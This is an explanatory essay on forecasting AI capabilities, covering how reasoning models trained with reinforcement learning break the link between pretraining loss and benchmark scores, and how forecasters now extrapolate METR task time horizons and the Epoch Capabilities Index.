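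The invented test above shows why. Suppose a developer's best model has a loss of 2.20, and the developer wants to know how a model with a loss of 1.95 will do. The future model should score 80% if the curve's midpoint is at 2.0, but 45% if it is at 1.9. The present model should score 26.3% in the first case and 25.2% in the second. On a test with 1,000 questions, luck alone typically shifts a score by about 1.4 points, so the developer cannot tell which curve is right.

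Lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 12 times as much compute, according to the published Chinchilla constants. Compute would grow that much in nearly three years at the rate Cotra assumed for the period after 2025, or in about one year at the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Astral Codex Ten cites. This example assumes that the midpoint is uncertain by only 0.1 nats and that the task already has a benchmark.

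The 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained are a real example of the same problem. All of them scored close to chance on the four harder benchmarks, even as their scores on the other eight improved. Someone with only those results could have forecast the eight well but could not have found the threshold at a loss of 2.2. It appeared only when larger training runs crossed it, and Du and colleagues caution that there may or may not be further thresholds at lower losses.

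Models with the same loss can therefore have the same abilities, even if those abilities are hard to predict. Lourie, Cho and colleagues say this correspondence holds even for capabilities that are hard to know in advance. The learned predictor in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* works on tasks it was not trained on, but it requires the model's earlier accuracy results on the task.

Transformative AI is harder to forecast. In 2020 no benchmark tracked progress towards automating scientific research, so forecasters had no early results to extrapolate from. Finnveden had to use ordinary language tests as a stand-in, and the Direct Approach derived a threshold from theory, using inputs that Epoch's staff guessed.

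Even a well-measured curve from loss to benchmark score goes out of date when developers improve post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that better post-training can raise scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute.

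## From late 2024: reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raise ability at the same loss

OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in late 2024. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before answering. Developers make one by further training an ordinary base model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This doesn't change the base model's pretraining loss, so a forecast that measures progress by that loss leaves out any ability the later training adds.

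### Training on checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one version of the procedure. The model writes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A further reward, with equal weight, is for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.) Each attempt then gets a score called its advantage:

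advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

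Pretraining penalises a model for being right more often than the people who wrote its training text. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, whether or not a person would have reasoned the same way. If the model succeeds more often when it checks its work or tries another approach, training reinforces that behaviour, and its answers get longer without anyone telling it to think for longer.

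### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In its cleanest experiment, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without worked solutions written by people. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question.

The researchers tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary school students in which every answer is a whole number. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training. When the model made several attempts and gave its most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the single-attempt score as 71.0%, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper.)

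Two models with the same pretraining loss thus scored 15.6% and 77.9%, and voting raised the score further without changing any parameters. No curve that predicts accuracy from pretraining loss alone can fit all three results.

The extra training also took only 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Under the published Chinchilla constants, adding that much compute to pretraining would have lowered the reducible loss by about 0.6%.

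Some of the improvement may reflect better formatting. Base models often give unformatted or nonsensical responses when their prompt contains no examples, so 15.6% probably understates what DeepSeek-V3-Base could do. But formatting is unlikely to explain the later gains. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

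Another possible explanation is that the base model's training text already contained reasoning by other AI systems. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, makes this less plausible as a general explanation. Microsoft used no synthetic text in pretraining, tried to remove AI-generated pages from its data, and started reinforcement learning from a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces. The finished model still scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

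### Compute spent on answering

Inference compute is the compute used to run a model after training. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model that generates 20 times as many tokens uses about 20 times as much inference compute. Developers can also use inference compute for repeated attempts, or to search through possible moves or steps, as AlphaZero does in board games.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

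1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99%. This helps only if a person or program can recognise the right attempt. A program can check a formal proof, but picking the best of 500 business plans is much harder.

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much training compute a developer could save by spending more on inference. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives their results for three kinds of task, relative to models such as GPT-4:

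| Task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 orders of magnitude | About 1 order of magnitude |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 2–3 | About 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 |

They had seen the largest trade only in programming problems and formal mathematics.

Using six orders of magnitude more compute per answer to save four orders of magnitude in training can be worthwhile, because answering one question takes very little compute compared with training. The paper's rule of thumb is that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, and a million times as much is still less than a millionth of the training compute. The trade is attractive for a few valuable problems, such as a company's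 own research, but expensive for a product that answers millions of people.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that early reasoning models performed as well as ordinary models that used about ten times as much pretraining compute. The estimate covers graduate-level science questions and two sets of mathematics problems, and it combines the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers.

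Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared groups of models whose training compute differed by a factor of ten. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the group with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens and the group with more needed 111,300. The essay equates one order of magnitude of training compute with 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks. The comparison is loose because each group contains the best ten models at a given token budget, and the models also differ in age and post-training.

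The same analysis shows that this trade has limits, because scores level off as token use grows and models with more training compute do better at every token budget. The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the task. On a benchmark of scientific programming, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much per extra token as gpt-oss-20b, which had a ninth of the training compute. On a test of tool use, the smaller model gained more.

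A tenfold gain brings a forecast date forward by about 2.6 years at the growth rate Cotra assumed, or by about one year at the faster rate that Astral Codex Ten cites. If longer reasoning were a one-time improvement, the dates would move once and the old trend would resume. If developers can keep adding to it, as the faster recent growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index might suggest, yearly progress also speeds up.

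### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues looked for an equivalent of the pretraining scaling laws. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back, and fitted an S-curve to the share solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness.

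Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 60% and B is 1. At C_mid the model solves 45% of the problems. Ten times as much compute raises this to 57%, and a hundred times as much raises it to just under 60%. So a small amount of compute can bring large gains early in training, but a forecaster who extends the steep part of the curve will soon predict far too much improvement.

Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model to closely predict the results of the next 50,000. This extrapolation is much shorter than those in pretraining. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

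The ceiling can change even when the base model stays the same. Using higher numerical precision in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. A forecaster who fitted the curve before the change in precision would have underestimated the ceiling.

Microsoft AI reports gains that continued over thousands of training steps, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The S-curve is nearly straight in its middle section, so these gains could still level off later. Microsoft also changed things that the formula holds fixed. It raised the limit on the length of an attempt from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and it moved to newer base models during the run by training them on successful attempts from earlier stages. The steady gains are therefore better evidence of how well a developer can keep improving the whole process than of what more compute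 would do for one base model.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted a straight line and an S-curve to two runs, then nearly doubled the compute. The curves were almost identical over the range used for fitting. Beyond it, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on code began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less so for programming and planning.

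### Information per FLOP

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can replace the growth of pretraining. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much a model can learn per token with each method. In pretraining, every token shows the model what came next, which is worth about 3 bits of information late in training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether it succeeded.

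A success-or-failure result provides at most one bit of information, and it provides that much only when the two outcomes are equally likely. At a 5% success rate, the average falls to 0.29 bits. For tasks that need a million tokens, this is at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that information per token falls overall by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

He concedes that the ceiling may be a poor guide to usefulness, because knowing whether a proof worked is nearly always relevant, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is the exact wording of unimportant text. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit per attempt.

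R1-Zero's benchmark scores rose even though its reward provided very little information. Its 10,400 training steps produced about 5.3 million attempts, so the accuracy reward provided at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining text provided roughly 30 trillion bits. The number of bits doesn't determine how much a benchmark score will rise, but it may limit how many different things a model can learn. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning will produce less breadth, with fewer gains in areas that developers did not train on.

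In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns to inference and reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about a 10,000-fold increase. He estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the typical step between GPT generations, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

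Such increases added little to total compute at first because reinforcement learning used so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they already were for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two before the gains available for little extra compute ran out.

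Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) counters that these estimates rest on a few points read from charts, most of which have no numbers on their compute axes. Better methods also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as DeepSeek's method, though at much lower compute than OpenAI used. Ord's factor of 10,000 is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's early training runs than about later ones. High inference costs also don't last long, since by Epoch's rough estimate the price of reaching a given level of ability falls about five- to tenfold a year.

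### Creating ability or drawing it out

R1-Zero may have gained so much from so little information because the base model could already solve the problems but rarely did. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Models did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

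Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But given 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only one.

Yue and colleagues also found that base models gave reasonably high probability to the solutions that models wrote after reinforcement learning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning helps a model more efficiently find solutions it could already produce, but adds no new reasoning. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's solutions, did expand the range of problems the smaller model could solve.

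With enough attempts, a base model can get correct answers by luck. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the AIME, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge for the base model. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain most of its successes, but six problems is a small sample. Cheng and colleagues cite later work in which judging the reasoning instead of the answer changed the comparison with the base model, and other work in which longer training did extend coverage.

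Their experiments produced both outcomes. In mathematics, trained models usually solved fewer problems than the base model when given 1,024 attempts at each problem. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the share solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change.

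Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies behind the answers to 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may not be new, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that coverage can widen or narrow just because existing strategies are used more or less often.

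For a forecaster, whether training creates an ability or draws out an existing one matters less than how rarely the model showed it before. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 97%, it completes the task 54% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it was too unreliable for anyone to use for the whole task. Epoch AI similarly says that reinforcement learning made many of the tasks METR uses possible for models that previously could not do them with any amount of inference compute.

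The base model still matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study of chess models, reports that the best split of compute between parameters and data was nearly the same for validation loss as for success at chess puzzles before reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also stayed ahead after training on worked solutions, which gave them a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Loss can therefore rank base models that go through the same later training, but it cannot predict how well any of them will do when that training improves.

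### What happens to the older bridges

The training compute rule C ≈ 6ND counts only pretraining. Reinforcement learning adds about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, two to generate it and six to learn from it, and inference adds more with every answer. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. A forecaster who ranked the two by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 in capability.

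Adding all the FLOP together doesn't solve the problem, because a FLOP adds a different amount of ability at each stage. The first 3.75% that DeepSeek put into reinforcement learning raised ability far more than the same amount of extra pretraining would have. Forecasters can count the difference as a gain in effective compute, but the gain depends on the task. It may be a factor of ten on science questions, more on formal proofs and much less where nobody can check the answer.

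A target for pretraining loss now overstates the compute required for any task that a developer can train on directly. The Direct Approach's 10,000-token case requires a reducible loss below 0.01 nats, but R1-Zero improved on the AIME without any reduction in pretraining loss. The Direct Approach's compute estimate can still be an upper bound, subject to uncertainty about the loss floor, but it is further from the true requirement than it looked in 2023.

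Better reasoning can also make a model easier to recognise. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English within a chain of thought, which any judge would notice. DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, which made the model's text more readable but slightly reduced its performance.

**Effective horizon length.** Cotra's critics argued in 2020 that a pretrained model might need only a few long attempts at a task, which would limit the compute that long horizons require. R1-Zero, for example, took 5.3 million attempts. The table uses that count for a model the size of MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion parameters for each token and took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain.

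| Tokens per attempt | Example | FLOP for reinforcement learning | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A long mathematics solution | 1.5 × 10²² | 0.2% |
| 1 million | A task that takes a person an hour and a half | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 21% |
| 100 million | A month of a person's work | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 21 times as much |

The token count for the 90-minute task is Ord's guess for OpenAI's o3, and the last row assumes the same rate for a month. The calculation leaves out the extra compute needed to process very long contexts. The shares would be higher in GPU-hours, because chips generate text less efficiently than they process it in pretraining.

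As in Cotra's formula, compute rises in proportion to the length of an attempt, but only for this stage of training. That length barely affects total training compute when the tasks are mathematics problems, but it would determine most of the total for month-long projects.

Developers can reduce the compute required in some of the ways Cotra anticipated. For example, Microsoft raised the length limit gradually, so the model did much of its learning while attempts were still short. The count of 5.3 million attempts also comes from mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards, and a model that has already learned to plan from shorter tasks may need far fewer attempts at a month-long one.

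## 2025 and 2026: forecasts built on task length and benchmark indices

Pretraining loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so several forecasts since 2025 have instead extrapolated trends in what finished models can do. The two main bridge variables are METR's task time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the task time horizon. METR's suite grew to 228 tasks in January 2026. Most involve software, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each result. METR times software engineers on every task, usually over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate.

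Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, a reflects the system's ability, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(a/b). Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour and b is 0.6:

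| Human time for the task | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 30 hours | 5% |

The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is about the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found.

Systems with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks tend to succeed at some of them nearly every time and fail at others nearly every time, rather than having an even chance at each. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would be all successes or all failures, but they found that 83% were.

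Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It has grown faster since 2024. METR first estimated the doubling time for that period at 109 days, then at 89 days after enlarging its task suite. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Other analysts of the same data estimate a doubling time of about four months, or an eightfold increase each year.

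GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January she had predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

### How Epoch AI combines many benchmarks

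Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score close to chance and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

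Suppose two hypothetical benchmarks both have k = 1, with difficulties of 0 and 3. A model with an ability of 1 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, while a model with an ability of 3 should score 95% and 50%. A third model tested only on the hard benchmark would also get an ability of 3 if it scored 50%. Models tested on both benchmarks therefore make it possible to compare older models tested only on the easy one with newer models tested only on the hard one.

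The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 20 points represents as much progress as the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of about 159 to 166. The trend in pretraining loss did not change in a similar way in 2024.

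Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the change is real. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checks how well they predict later results. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of setting. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers.

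Evaluators also use the ECI to assess whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 a year from there to Fable 5. Over nearly the same periods, the best score from any company rose by about 15 and then 18 points a year, so some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with OpenAI.

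### From a time horizon to a forecast date

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One of its timeline models extended METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a leading AI company would be if all its programmers matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. With median inputs, the model predicted a superhuman coder in September 2028 if the horizon grew exponentially with effective compute, and in January 2027 if it grew faster than exponentially.

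The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has an earlier milestone called the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The forecast has four main steps:

1. Estimate from past models how the time horizon grows with effective compute.
2. Choose the horizon that an automated coder would need.
3. Extend the trend to that horizon to find the effective compute required.
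4. Project the growth of effective compute from training compute and software research, including the help that AI gives to the research.

The model takes its compute requirement from the time horizon trend instead of Cotra's biological anchors, but it still compares that requirement with projected compute supply.

The supply of effective compute still matters when forecasting from task length. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling takes about 2.2 times as much effective compute. Extending the horizon from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or about 340 times as much effective compute. That would take two and a half years at the current growth rate, but more than six years if growth fell to the 2.5-fold a year that Cotra assumed in 2020. A forecast that extended the horizon by calendar date alone would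 miss this delay.

With median inputs, the new model moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Most of this five-year delay came from the supply side rather than the bridge assumption. About two years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before then, one from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one from counting the compute needed for experiments. About one year came from updated inputs, most of them about how the time horizon grows.

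The bridge assumption can still change the forecast date a lot. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, so each doubling should eventually take less effort than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whereas it would always stay finite if every doubling took four months.

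Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the steady trend gave 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing only the input that controls this acceleration could move the arrival date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight inputs instead of 33.

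### Which horizon is enough?

Forecasters who use METR's trend don't need to guess Cotra's effective horizon length, but they have to judge what length of task an AI must be able to do before it can replace a programmer or transform the economy. Kokotajlo considers this very uncertain, and asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether an automated coder would need a horizon of 100 years.

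The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes steady doubling. It counts a week as 40 working hours, a month as 167 and a year as 2,000.

| 50% horizon required | Doublings | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.7 | July 2026 | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| One month | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
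| One year | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

Raising the requirement from a week to a year delays the date by about 23 months at the four-month rate, and by more than three years at the original seven-month rate. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds another nine months at the four-month rate, if the 80% horizon remains a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that range puts the one-year threshold between September 2027 and December 2028.

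These shifts are small compared with those in older forecasts because the horizon is growing so fast. Kokotajlo's range from one month to 100 years spans 10.2 doublings, which would take nearly three and a half years at the four-month rate. If the horizon started at 12 hours and followed the accelerating trend above, it would cross that range in only 18 months. The more a forecaster expects the trend to accelerate, the less the date depends on the threshold and the more it depends on the assumed acceleration.

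Forecasting from the ECI requires the same kind of choice. If the top score rises 14 points a year from Fable 5's, it would reach 180 in about September 2027 and 200 in early 2029. Neither score has any known connection to transformative AI. It is easier to argue about whether a time horizon of one month is enough for transformative AI, because that horizon describes a kind of work.

### Does an hour of human time always mean the same thing?

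In METR's curve, each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve shared by all the systems and estimated each task's difficulty from the systems' results.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. An AI that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to being able to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours requires a much larger gain in ability, even though both steps are tenfold increases and look equal on a chart of time horizons.

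The researchers checked the new curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting results on the rest. It did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because it improved the estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Estimates for the strongest systems changed little, so the correction affects the history of progress around GPT-4 more than the starting point of a forecast made now.

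The same problem could recur at longer horizons. The suite's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so even the one-week threshold is beyond the data. AI could move from week-long to month-long tasks much faster than the eight months in the table if difficulty barely rises over that range, or take far longer if it rises steeply. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that the straight-line relationship will continue.

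They also found that their rescaled estimates of general ability matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record ability accurately even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. That would make it more like the ECI, which tracks progress but does not show what kind of work a model can do.

Errors in the human times are another concern. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable:

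- Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If task length doubles every four months, a 2.3-fold difference in task length shifts a forecast by about five months. A 10% change in the doubling time shifts the date of the one-year threshold by three months.

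ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, its recorded times understate the length of long tasks relative to short ones, and the true horizon is growing faster than METR's chart shows.

Past data also do not determine the shape of the trend. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves that matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A forecaster who prefers an accelerating curve therefore has to justify it with an argument about how AI will develop.

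### Running out of hard tasks

The best models now succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their measured horizons depend on a few long ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 critique, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, many of them cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs. A model that solved one or two more of these tasks would get a much longer horizon.

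Analysis choices also matter more now. When METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers for each model, so when a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter. METR acknowledges that this can lower the 80% horizon even though the model has not become worse at any task.

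Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody could then tell steady growth from the start of a sharp acceleration.

METR released an update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks, with estimated human completion times, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The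 models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This affects what counts as an automated coder. A company might be able to replace its programmers with AI that writes code to a clear specification but still need people to decide which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project calls this second skill research taste, treats it separately from coding, and expects full automation of research to come later.

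### Benchmark tasks and real work

Companies have good reason to train models on tasks like METR's because customers want AI that can program. That training improves the measured horizon but may do less for other work. Critics point out that agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence against this concern. In a comment on an article in Transformer, one critic argued that other time horizon measures also rely on unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long humans take, and that models are heavily trained for those tests too.

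Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of its difficulty outside software. *BRIDGE* (2026) reports that human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks, and uses this relationship to estimate how long people would take on tasks in other benchmarks. But Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of paid work, that found only a weak link between human time and AI success. If an AI fails at many ten-minute office tasks and succeeds at many two-hour ones, a single time horizon is of little use for predicting which jobs it can do.

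The most direct challenge comes from data on work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with benchmark trends at 80% reliability. Horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

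If the gap stayed constant at 33 times, every date in the table would be about 20 months later, assuming a doubling time of four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends imply. If so, a four-month doubling time is too short for real work, and the delay is longer for higher thresholds. However, the comparison covers only four months, and its benchmark horizons were converted from the ECI rather than measured directly.

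Even an accurate horizon for real work would not show how much AI speeds up a company's work. People still have to write instructions, wait for results and correct mistakes. METR notes that measuring this takes detailed records of how they work. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but nobody had measured that regularly enough to establish a trend.

### Loss compared with direct measures

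| | Pretraining loss | Task time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the target | Measures prediction of text | Measures finished tasks, mostly in software | Measures answers to many tests |
| Smoothness | Follows a scaling law in compute | Roughly exponential over time, with wide intervals for the newest models | Roughly linear over time since late 2024 |
| Saturation | Keeps falling towards an uncertain floor | Runs out of data at about 30 hours in the 228-task suite | Needs new, harder benchmarks |
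| Dependence on test design | Text and tokenizer | Choice of tasks, human times and scoring | Choice of benchmarks |

Time horizons and the ECI are closer to what forecasters want to know, but using them means giving up the well-tested relationship between loss and compute. Trends in both measures combine the effects of larger training runs, better training methods and more compute used for answering. If progress from one of these sources slows, the past trend does not show how much overall progress will slow.

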